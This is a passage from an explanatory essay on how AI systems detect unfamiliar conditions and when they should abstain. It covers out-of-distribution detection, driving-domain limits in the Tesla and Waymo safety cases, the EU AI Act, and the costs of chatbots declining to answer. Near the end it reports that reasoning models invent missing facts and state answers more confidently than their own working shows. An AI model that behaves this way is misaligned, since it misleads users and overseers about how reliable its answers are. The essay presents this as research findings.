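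Even the best method was still far too confident on new kinds of data. In a test on DNA, the classifiers learned ten classes of bacteria and were then given sequences from sixty more. Of the answers that the best method gave with at least 90% confidence, fewer than 65% were right. An ensemble of ten networks also needs ten times the computation and memory of one.

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) used disagreement to choose how a simulated car should drive. The planners learned by imitating an expert driver in one virtual town and were then tested on roundabouts, hills and odd-angled turns that the town did not have. Two earlier planners that almost always succeeded on a standard driving test completed only 8% and 20% of the roundabout trials.

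Each network in the ensemble rates how likely an expert would be to choose a plan. In a simplified example, three networks rate plan A at 9, 9 and 1 out of 10 and plan B at 6, 6 and 6. Plan A has the higher average, but the disagreement in its ratings suggests that the situation is unfamiliar. A cautious rule scores each plan by its lowest rating, which favors B. With this rule, the success rate was 42% on roundabouts, compared with 20% for the best earlier planner, and 87.5% on hills, compared with 70%.

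Filos and colleagues also looked at 50 scenes per method that ended in a crash. Four seconds before impact, the spread in the ensemble's ratings was a useful warning, but a single network's rating was not. A car could use such a warning to ask a human driver to take over, and the planners improved when they learned from the help they received. But most of the 50 roundabout trials still failed, and with so few trials the exact success rates are uncertain.

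Rain can also make the models in an ensemble disagree. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a case with heavy rain and a partly hidden object in which the models' confidence ranged very widely. The disagreement correctly marked the scene as difficult. However, the ensemble's confidence that something was there rose late and in sudden bursts, which can leave a car too little time to slow down, and the paper describes the result as unsafe to drive on.

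Agreement among networks is less informative than disagreement. All the networks in the example learned from the same dry roads. If none of them has a feature for standing water, all five may give "clear road" a probability of 95%, and so will their average.

### Measuring distance and training on noise

A system could instead measure how far each input is from its training data. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, an older design, does this automatically. Each training example adds to the scores of nearby inputs, and its influence fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so a network with two categories gives each a probability of about 50%. Its confidence stays at chance unless nearby data raise it, whereas a ReLU network's confidence can keep rising as inputs move farther away. The "can't answer" features that Lindsey and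 colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku work on a similar principle, since they are active unless a familiar name suppresses them.

Sikar (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, proposes using incoming data's distance from the training data as an explicit safety limit. Engineers would measure how a network's accuracy falls as this distance grows and use the results to choose a cutoff. Beyond that cutoff, the system would stop or hand control to a person. Sikar demonstrates the idea only on a toy image task.

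Choosing the right kind of distance is hard. Comparing raw pixels might put a harmless change, such as a low sun, further from the training data than a flooded road under a familiar grey sky. Comparing the network's features would ignore changes in colour and light that don't matter to its task, but if wet and dry roads produce the same features, the distance between them is zero.

Developers can also train a network to be unsure. Hein and colleagues added images of random noise to the training set and rewarded the network for spreading its probability evenly across the categories when it saw them, or when it saw the nearby variations that made it most confident. The network remained as accurate on ordinary photographs. Its average confidence on house numbers, which looked nothing like the familiar photographs, fell from 80.0% to 26.3%, and the AUROC for telling the two apart rose from 0.85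 to 0.98. But the training did not help with new objects in similar-looking photographs. On photographs from 100 other everyday categories, the network's confidence stayed at 76.4%.

Cheon and Paik (2024), at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), developed a newer method that trains a network on noise before any real data. Their paper, *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, traces much of the problem to the random numbers a network starts with. They found that untrained networks already favour some categories with high confidence. In their method, the network trains on images of pure noise with random labels, and the images and labels are new at every step. It cannot learn to predict these labels, so the best it can do is give each of ten categories a probability near 10%. Training on real images then starts from there, and confidence rises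 roughly in step with accuracy.

The networks had two to six layers and were trained on 500 to 32,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The noise stage reduced calibration error at every size. It also lowered confidence on images of house numbers, which made them easier to separate from familiar images. The study, "Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration", appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026. In its press release *AI Learns to Say "I'm Not Sure"* (2026), KAIST says it expects the method to be useful in autonomous driving, medical AI and generative AI.

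The evidence for that is thin. Cheon and Paik acknowledge in their 2024 preprint that they used simple tasks and small networks and did not validate the method in real applications. House numbers look very different from animals and vehicles, but a wet road looks much like a dry one, so training on dry roads could raise the network's confidence on both. Their networks also use ReLU units, so the proof by Hein and colleagues still applies, and confidence must approach 100% for inputs far enough from the training data. Starting from chance may reduce overconfidence on the inputs that matter in practice, but it does not remove the tendency.

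### What theory allows

The methods so far might fail only because nobody has found the right one. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues, examines whether there could be a method with a guarantee. The task is to sort familiar inputs into their categories and to label everything else "unknown", after learning from familiar inputs alone. The total error is a weighted average:

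(1 − π) × error on familiar inputs + π × error on unfamiliar inputs

Here π is the share of unfamiliar inputs. A guarantee would mean that, with enough training data, the total error comes close to the lowest the available classifiers can achieve, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

Recognising unfamiliar conditions is hard because the training data hold no information about them. If the data consist of the same dry roads in two cities, the learner produces the same classifier for both, even if the unfamiliar condition is flooding in one city and snow in the other. That classifier would have to recognise both conditions without having data on either. If a familiar and an unfamiliar scene can look identical to the camera, even the best possible rule will get one of them wrong.

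The guarantee is hard to meet even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. For one simple version of that case, the paper proves that the guarantee holds only if the learner can choose from every possible rule, except perhaps the one that labels everything "unknown". If any other rule is missing, one can construct a set of unfamiliar inputs that no available rule handles correctly. A network of fixed size cannot represent every possible rule for sorting images.

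Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the earlier theory "highly pessimistic" and note that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires a single amount of training data to be enough for every problem of a given type. Non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the problem, and several of the negative results become positive under this weaker requirement. The weaker guarantee is less useful to engineers, who may not know in advance how much data is enough for their particular problem.

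The negative results concern the worst case, and weather conditions are not designed to defeat a particular network. The results rule out a detector that is certain to work on every unfamiliar input, but one that usually detects rain is still possible.

### Gaps that someone has thought of

Developers don't have to detect rain as something unfamiliar if they can collect images of it. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor (2026) used images of different weather to adjust an object detector without retraining it. The detector reports an object only when its confidence is above a threshold, and Taylor wanted it to miss no more than 20% of objects. With a single threshold for all weather, it missed more than that in fog. With separate thresholds, each set using labelled images from one kind of weather, it stayed within the limit in every condition of a bad-weather test set.

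The drawback was false alarms, which ranged from 1.6 to 117 per image depending on the conditions and the test set. Taylor therefore also lets the user choose λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. The detector should then report an object when the probability that it is real is at least 1/(1 + λ), by the same reasoning as Chow's rule. With λ = 9, it reports anything with a probability of 10% or more. The probabilities have to be correct for the current weather, which again requires suitable data.

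The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that nobody can collect images of a condition they have not thought of. In a 2016 interview he said that driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty with snow, rain or anything they had not seen before. He argued that machine learning depends on how closely the real world resembles the training data. But people can use common sense where they have little experience. For example, someone who has hardly ever seen a parade can still work out from the crowd that they should stop and wait.

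Marcus returned to the interview in a 2023 essay, *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, and said that nearly every word still applied, though he conceded that snow and rain had become less of a problem. He was now concerned about edge cases, the rare situations that no list can cover. His example was a driverless car that had got stuck in concrete in San Francisco, days after regulators allowed two companies to operate throughout the city at all hours.

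The concession about rain supports part of his argument, since safety did depend on what the data covered, and developers could fill this gap with data and better sensors because everyone could see it. But it weakens another part, because a problem he once presented as a limit of the technology shrank without the kind of reasoning he considers necessary. He also cites single incidents without figures for how often such failures happen per mile or how human drivers compare, so the essay can't show whether the remaining edge cases make the cars unacceptably dangerous.

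The distinction between anticipated and unanticipated gaps also affects how to read the experiments. The option that worked so well for Fauzan and Surya named the problem, an unclear image, because they knew they were adding fog. When they offered a plain "I don't know" instead, one model was slower to choose it than its falling accuracy warranted. House numbers, roundabouts and simulated fog are likewise unfamiliar to the networks, but the people who chose them already had them in mind.

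A developer can still test how a system handles the unexpected by leaving a known condition out of training and checking whether the system detects it. Mahin and colleagues ran this kind of test. If an alarm developed without images of rain goes off in rain, and another developed without images of snow goes off in snow, there is some reason to hope that such an alarm will also react to wet concrete. That hope is stronger the more the new hazard resembles the tested ones, so the developer again has to judge how similar they are.

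## The view that limits must be set from outside the system

A developer who cannot count on a network to notice unfamiliar conditions can still decide in advance where it may operate. Most standards bodies and regulators take this approach. People declare the conditions in which a system works, someone monitors whether those conditions hold, and the system stops or hands over control when they don't. A car trained without rain would be limited to dry roads, and a rain sensor could enforce that limit even if the car's camera network remained highly confident on wet asphalt.

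This approach relies much less on the system's self-knowledge than on the people around it. They have to know what the training and testing covered, define the boundary in measurable terms, and find a way for the system to stop without creating a new danger. Tesla and the robotaxi company Waymo have both had trouble with this, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has published documents on both cases.

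### Declaring where a car may drive

The vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, whose standard J3016 (2021) defines the main terms of driving automation, including the operational design domain. A robotaxi's domain might be mapped city streets with speed limits up to 45 mph, by day or night, in rain but not snow. An international standard, ISO 34503 (2023), sorts such conditions into scenery (roads and junctions), environment (weather and light) and dynamic elements (traffic and the car's own movement).

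A limit is useful only if someone can check it. A sensor or a weather service can confirm "rain below 5 mm an hour", but nobody can consistently enforce a limit like "good weather".

J3016 defines terms but sets no safety requirements, so manufacturers choose their own domains. Regulators sometimes set part of them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), for instance, approves where a driverless service may operate, and Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Cover Sheet* (2025) mentions an expansion to more of the San Francisco Peninsula.

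The standard also defines six levels of automation, which differ in who must notice that a limit is near and who then takes over.

| Level | Who drives | Who must notice the limit | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person | The person | Nobody, since the person is already driving |
| 1 | A person, while the system either steers or controls speed | The driver | The driver, immediately |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road | The driver | The driver, immediately |
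| 3 | The system, within its domain | The system, which asks the user to take over | The user, after a warning |
| 4 | The system, within its domain | The system | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system | The system |

J3016's term for taking over is "fallback". At Level 4, where nobody in the car has to be ready to drive, the system must bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip can't continue. If rain approached the limit, a Level 4 car might refuse new passengers, leave the fast road and park out of traffic. Even a Level 5 car would need a fallback for a blizzard in which no human could drive.

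People therefore set the boundary, but from Level 3 upwards the system has to detect when the car reaches it. At Level 2 the driver has to do this, even though the car may have steered faultlessly for an hour.

### Tesla and the detection of poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. NHTSA (2025) objected to Tesla messages that implied the car could drive safely without the continuous monitoring a Level 2 system requires.

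FSD relies entirely on cameras to see the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which checks whether the car's own cameras can still see well enough and warns the driver if they can't. A car that detects no vehicle ahead can carry on if the road is empty, but it shouldn't if the sun is shining into its cameras.

Four crashes prompted NHTSA to open a preliminary inquiry in October 2024 into whether FSD responds properly to reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. One person died and another was injured. Two NHTSA summaries titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describe the findings, one closing the preliminary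 inquiry and the other opening the engineering analysis.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Timing is a large part of the problem. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, asked Tesla how long its system takes to recognise that something is obscuring its view, to decide whether to stay engaged, and to alert the driver. Suppose each step takes one second, and the driver needs another 1.5 seconds to look up and brake. At 65 mph the car travels about 130 metres before it begins to slow. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, an alert that starts when the car ahead comes into view is too late, so the system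 has to warn about the fog itself.

The warning must also be noticeable. NHTSA asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked about Tesla's changes to reduce false detections and needless braking. These questions are connected because drivers learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too often. Suppose the cameras cannot see well enough in 1% of driving minutes, and the detector flags 95% of those minutes and 2% of the rest. In 10,000 minutes, it raises 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so about two alarms in three are false. With a higher threshold, the detector would annoy drivers less but miss more of the dangerous minutes.

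NHTSA also asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla had used to train and test two versions of the detector, and how often each version missed a hazard or raised a false alarm. It also asked Tesla to describe any conditions that the system cannot recognise, which Tesla can do only for conditions its engineers have thought to test.

### What Tesla replied and what drivers heard

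Tesla started developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

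Tesla also claimed in an April 2025 earnings call that a more basic improvement, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the loss of vision from glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim and for Tesla's view of whether the capability would have helped in each crash. Even if the claim is correct, it covers only glare, and some of the crashes involved fog or dust.

A declared limit helps only if the person responsible for observing it knows about it. The July letter lists fifteen public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. When someone wrote that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Its website states that active supervision is required, but in smaller print at the bottom of the page. A Level 2 system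 relies on the driver to take over, and a driver who believed the posts would have no reason to do so when fog appeared.

The driver can fail as a fallback for other reasons too. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026, when a Tesla entered a closed section of freeway and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, and nothing yet shows that poor visibility contributed. But a sleeping driver could not have responded to any alert, however early.

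NHTSA has not concluded that FSD has a defect. Nine crashes among millions of cars don't give a crash rate, since NHTSA's summaries don't include how far the cars drove in fog or glare, or how often human drivers crash in the same conditions. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so NHTSA thinks crashes may have been under-reported. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

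Tesla had until 12 August to answer the letter, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for the question about reducing false alarms. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). In October, Digital Trends still described the inquiry as under way.

### Waymo and the flooded road

Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver, so the system has to provide its own fallback. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026) that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt.

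Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet at the time. It described the defect as a problem with how the cars responded to what they detected. On faster roads, they might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.

Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank. Its software may have weighed the danger of the water against the danger of stopping in a fast lane, where another car might hit it from behind. Most water on a road is shallow, and a car that stopped at every puddle would be a hazard. If driving into impassable water is 100 times as harmful as stopping, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is impassable exceeds 1%. If the software treats the harms as equal, the car will drive on unless the software is nearly certain that the road is impassable. The software's confidence could be perfectly calibrated in both cases, and the mistake would be in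 the weights given to the two harms, which people have to supply.

The company's first remedy was to narrow the operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to restrict service when and where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. It did this remotely and within hours, which is an advantage of limits that people set from outside. Retraining and testing a driving system would have taken far longer.

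But the restriction only made the car less likely to encounter floodwater, without changing how the car would respond to it. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

About a month after the San Antonio incident, another empty Waymo car drove into a flooded street, this time in Atlanta. The company suspended service there, and in Dallas and Houston ahead of severe weather, according to Quartz (2026). Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* put the total at five cities. The Atlanta incident shows how much an outside limit depends on prediction. A forecast can give the chance of heavy rain over a city, but it may miss a single street flooded by a blocked drain.

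Waymo defended its record while accepting the recall. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*) that the company had identified "an area of improvement" and was working on further software safeguards. They added that it provided over half a million trips every week in demanding conditions. According to the fuller statement in Traffic Technology Today, the company was also limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur during intense rain.

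### When stopping is the problem

On 18 November 2026 Waymo suspended its service throughout the Bay Area because a storm had flooded streets across San Francisco (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). The city's centre received 58.7 mm of rain that day, nearly as much as it normally gets in all of November.

This time the problem was that the cars stopped. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars that blocked intersections and seemed to be avoiding the water or unable to drive through it. One sat in the middle of a flooded crossing while other drivers went around it. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, counted at least five stranded cars, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). A passenger told the *San Francisco Chronicle*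 that her car stopped at a flooded junction and that Waymo's staff needed half an hour to move it remotely to the right-hand lane.

It is unclear whether the software stopped these cars or the water disabled them. If the software did, stopping was better than what the car in San Antonio did, but a car that halts in a flooded junction can still trap its passenger and block an ambulance. J3016's safe stop assumes that there is somewhere safe to stop, which may no longer be true by the time the car reaches the water.

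Waymo replied that it had followed the storm for hours beforehand, reduced the number of cars on the road and stayed in contact with emergency agencies. Service resumed the next day. Before the following storm, it acted earlier and withdrew every car. The company wrote, "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads" (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). The suspension began at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) attributes it to forecasts of severe rain, exceptionally high tides and official advice against unnecessary travel.

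The company's staff knew when to keep the cars off the roads because they had forecasts, which a car's cameras could not supply. Withdrawing the fleet is abstention across a whole city. It reduces coverage to zero, so it also cancels trips on streets that would have stayed dry. Waymo had reacted more narrowly on 25 December 2025, when it paused its San Francisco service after an official flash flood warning and resumed it once conditions improved, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported.

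Regulators can impose a limit when they find a company's own limits inadequate. On 17 November California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents that included three cars entering an active construction zone. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in every state. It had already suspended its freeway service in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June over the same kind of hazard, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). A company that tightens its own limits after a failure also decides when to loosen them, unless a regulator keeps that decision.

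### Impaired sight and a wrong response

NHTSA alleges that Tesla's system failed to detect that its own vision had deteriorated. Waymo reported that its system detected the water in San Antonio but responded wrongly. In the terms that Şenol and colleagues used for language models, the alleged Tesla failure is one of monitoring and the Waymo failure is one of control.

These cases are weak evidence about why a network might stay confident in weather it has never seen, because neither involves a system that had never been trained on rain. NHTSA distinguished ordinary rain and darkness from the conditions in its Tesla inquiry because a car can deal with them using wipers and headlights. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla had used, so missing training data are one of several possible explanations there. Waymo's car had detected the flood, which a system with no concept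 of standing water could hardly have done. The cases are better evidence about what happens after somebody has recognised a danger and tried to build a limit around it.

The two failures also differ in how well an outside limit can deal with them. Waymo could keep its cars away from places where a storm was likely to cause flooding, because storms take hours to arrive and weather services track them. Low sun can blind a camera within seconds at a single bend in a road. No regulator can list every such place, so a sensor on the car has to detect the glare. The detection can still be independent of the cameras. Radar doesn't depend on visible light, so if it detects an object that the cameras miss, the mismatch is a warning. Tesla removed its radar, and NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The document's content is not public, so it is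 too early to treat the title as evidence that radar would have prevented the crashes.

Failures of outside limits are also easier to fix. When Waymo's car entered the flood, engineers could identify the rule that had been too permissive and tighten it the same day. A network's internal confidence has no comparable rule to edit. However, engineers usually tighten a rule only after an incident.

### From roads to questions

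A car's domain is manageable because a few measurable quantities, such as speed, place, rainfall and light, describe most of it. A general-purpose chatbot accepts any text, so its developer can't list in advance the questions people will ask. There is also no external measurement, like rainfall for a car, that shows when a conversation is moving from familiar chemistry into obscure chemistry. Two questions may differ by a single name, yet the answer to one appears in thousands of documents and the answer to the other in none.

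Some limits can be set from outside the system. A developer can state the date at which the training data end, and software can compare that date with the date in a question. But Full Fact found chatbots presenting outdated rules as current, and in these cases the question contains no date. Someone who asks what identification to bring to a polling station doesn't know that the rule has changed, so a stated cut-off date gives them no reason to doubt the answer.

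A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is even less informative, because it applies equally to every reply and so doesn't help users distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, the small print on Tesla's website is accurate but gives drivers no information about the fog on a particular morning.

The method works better when an organisation narrows the chatbot's task. A council could offer a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits from the council's own pages and passes everything else to a member of staff. This domain is small enough for the council to write down, and the council can test the chatbot on residents' real questions. The extreme case is the database with a fixed list of questions that Kalai and colleagues describe.

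Even here, something has to decide whether a question belongs to the domain. "Can I park outside my mother's flat while she is in hospital?" might be about permits, disabled badges or hospital parking. The council would probably use another language model to sort such questions, and that model can be confidently wrong about borderline ones. The problem remains, as it did for Tesla's detector, but it is smaller because sorting questions by topic is easier than knowing every answer, and a resident whose question is wrongly rejected only has to wait for a member of staff.

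Narrowing the task also removes the breadth that people want from a general assistant. Outside limits therefore work well for a permit service or a single-purpose medical device, but only partly for a chatbot that people use for everything. The chatbot's developer can still limit its actions, for example by requiring a person's approval before it sends a payment. This contains the damage from wrong answers without anyone having to predict which answers will be wrong.

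### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has turned part of this approach into law. Its Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) places the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include systems for selecting job applicants, assessing students and judging creditworthiness, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to supply instructions for use to the organisation that deploys it.

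The instructions must state the system's intended purpose and its level of accuracy, including the measures the provider used to test it. They must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they cover how the system performs for particular groups of people. For a tool that ranks job applications, the instructions might state that the provider tested it on English-language applications for office jobs and that it is less accurate on translated ones.

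The Act defines "intended purpose" to include the context and conditions of use, which makes it similar to the operational design domain. The definition also covers the provider's promotional material, so a provider couldn't easily advertise a system for all conditions and then restrict it in the small print. Article 14 adds the other parts of the method by requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

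These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment on 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 13 wouldn't directly cover the driving system trained without rain even after those dates. The Act leaves motor vehicles to the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles, and requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adds to those rules.

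Whether a chatbot is high-risk under the Act depends on its use. One that people consult about recipes and birthdays is not, but a company that builds a chatbot into a recruitment tool normally becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to write the instructions. That company may know little about where the underlying model fails. Article 53 partly deals with this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give such companies enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025.

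Article 13 also has a narrower audience than its purpose might suggest, because the instructions go to the employer and not to the applicant the tool ranks. The instructions describe the system in general, so an employer who reads that accuracy falls on translated applications still has to work out which applications were translated. A provider can comply in full without the tool ever marking an individual ranking as doubtful.

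## The case for answering anyway, and the price of abstention

If users are given only a general warning about a system, they have to work out for themselves which answers are doubtful. A system that abstains from individual questions does this for them, but it also withholds some answers that would have been right. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, how useful a right answer is, and how well the system can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

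### When a doubtful answer is worth having

Many wrong answers can be caught quickly. Suppose you have forgotten the title of a film, and a chatbot's guess has a 40% chance of being right. Looking up the guess takes one minute, and finding the film without help takes ten. Checking the guess first takes 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7 minutes on average, so an answer that is probably wrong still saves three minutes on average. A programmer who can run tests on suggested code is in a similar position. The argument fails if people don't check, and in a study by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants mostly adopted the AI's wrong answers about films.

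Declining to answer can also do harm. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an injured person who asks friends how long they have to file a claim for damages. A friend who knows courts only from television should say "I don't know", but one who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the injured person can't afford a lawyer.

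Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield made the commercial case for answering in *The Conversation* in September 2025, in response to OpenAI's proposal to penalise wrong answers. He predicted that people used to confident replies would abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to, say, 30% of their questions. He also argued that the extra computation needed to estimate uncertainty makes sense where errors are expensive but is hard to justify for a consumer chatbot. His prediction depends on how often the chatbot would have to decline, and everyday questions are probably easier than the benchmark questions on which models decline most.

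Another argument is that developers should work on making models more capable instead of making them abstain. If a model answers every question and its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, its errors fall from 50 to 20 per 100 questions.

### One system at three thresholds

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measures the trade-off between errors and lost answers. He tested twelve versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 short factual questions. Each model answered every question and then judged whether its answer was true. Moon used labelled answers to other questions in the same set to convert that judgement into a probability, and released the answer only if the probability was above a threshold.

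The table gives average results per 1,000 questions. In the last two columns, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses either 1 or 20.

| Rule | Answered | Right | Wrong | Points if an error costs 1 | Points if an error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 474 | 526 | −52 | −10,046 |
| Answer above 50% | 460 | 327 | 133 | 194 | −2,333 |
| Answer above 75% | 170 | 139 | 31 | 108 | −481 |
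| Answer above 90% | 40 | 36 | 4 | 32 | −44 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first refusals remove more wrong answers than right ones. Moving from answering everything to a 50% threshold avoids 393 errors and loses 147 right answers. Raising the threshold to 75% avoids another 102 errors but loses another 188 right answers, and raising it to 90% avoids only 27 more errors and loses 103 more right answers.

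For trivia, where a wrong answer might lose a point or less, one of the first two rules is best. If errors carry no penalty, the system should answer everything. If the questions are instead about drug doses, the models make errors at the same rate, and a wrong dose does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, even the 90% threshold loses points. The system should then decline every question and refer people to a pharmacist. Under Chow's rule, it should answer a dosing question only when the probability of being right is above 20/21, or about 95%.

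These models are weak by current standards. A more accurate model would withhold fewer correct answers to reach the same error rate, which supports the argument from ability.

### Asking, searching and answering in part

A system that can't answer a question outright may still be able to help. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. "I don't know" would be accurate but unhelpful. A chatbot could ask for the weight, or explain that multiplying the weight in kilograms by five gives the dose in milligrams, so a 10 kg dog gets 50 mg.

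The best alternative depends on where the missing information is. A chatbot can ask when the user has it and search when a document contains it. It would need to ask for this dog's weight, because no website lists it, but search for an obscure researcher's birthday, because the user doesn't know the date. A partial answer is useful when only part of the reply is uncertain. The chatbot could tell the injured person that deadlines vary between jurisdictions and that the court office can confirm the local one, without guessing a number.

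These alternatives have drawbacks too. A question takes up the user's time, and a search may return an outdated page. Models also seldom ask for clarification unless prompted, as Sadi and colleagues found when they tested them with incomplete questions. But a model often has options besides guessing or refusing, which weakens Xing's prediction that a more cautious chatbot would drive its users away.

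### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench tests whether models abstain when a question has no definite answer. It has more than 35,000 such questions in 20 datasets, along with answerable ones. A question may lack a definite answer because the answer is unknown, the premise is false, a necessary detail is missing, or it asks for an opinion or about events after the model's training. A caveat, a request for clarification or a partial answer counts as abstention, so a model can do well without refusing to help.

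Kirichenko and colleagues tested how often 20 models abstained on unanswerable questions. The results ranged from nearly all of the questions, in a set with no known answers, to almost none, in a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference. Versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

The most surprising result was that two reasoning models, s1.1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They did worse even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training is supposed to help.

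The researchers made maths problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. For example, "A baker fills 12 trays with 20 rolls each. How many rolls are there?" would become "How many rolls are there?" The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and solved the resulting problem. Their working contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did. Letting s1.1 reason at greater length made it more accurate on answerable problems, but it abstained no better on one set of unanswerable problems and worse on another.

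The rewards used in training may be the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of open models, after each stage of its post-training. Learning from examples and from human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, though not on those with missing details. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, made abstention worse. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that scoring teaches models to guess, because such rewards favour a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models contain information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This suggests that their main weakness is in acting on that information.

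The 24% figure comes from two pairs of models that are now old, and the results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. A small language model marked the answers, and its marks matched human labels only 88% of the time. A prompt that described when to abstain partly corrected the weakness, making both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often without adding many needless abstentions.

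### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a benchmark's penalty in the question, so a model has to be able to adjust its caution to a number in the prompt. Moon tested this on the same twelve small models. He told them to abstain if their probability of being right was below 75%, and on average they abstained on 20% of questions. When he added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%.

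With the added line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it lowered the rate by 5.5 points. A model that follows the rule can't abstain less at a higher threshold unless the number in the prompt somehow changes its confidence, because any answer that meets a 90% threshold also meets a 50% one.

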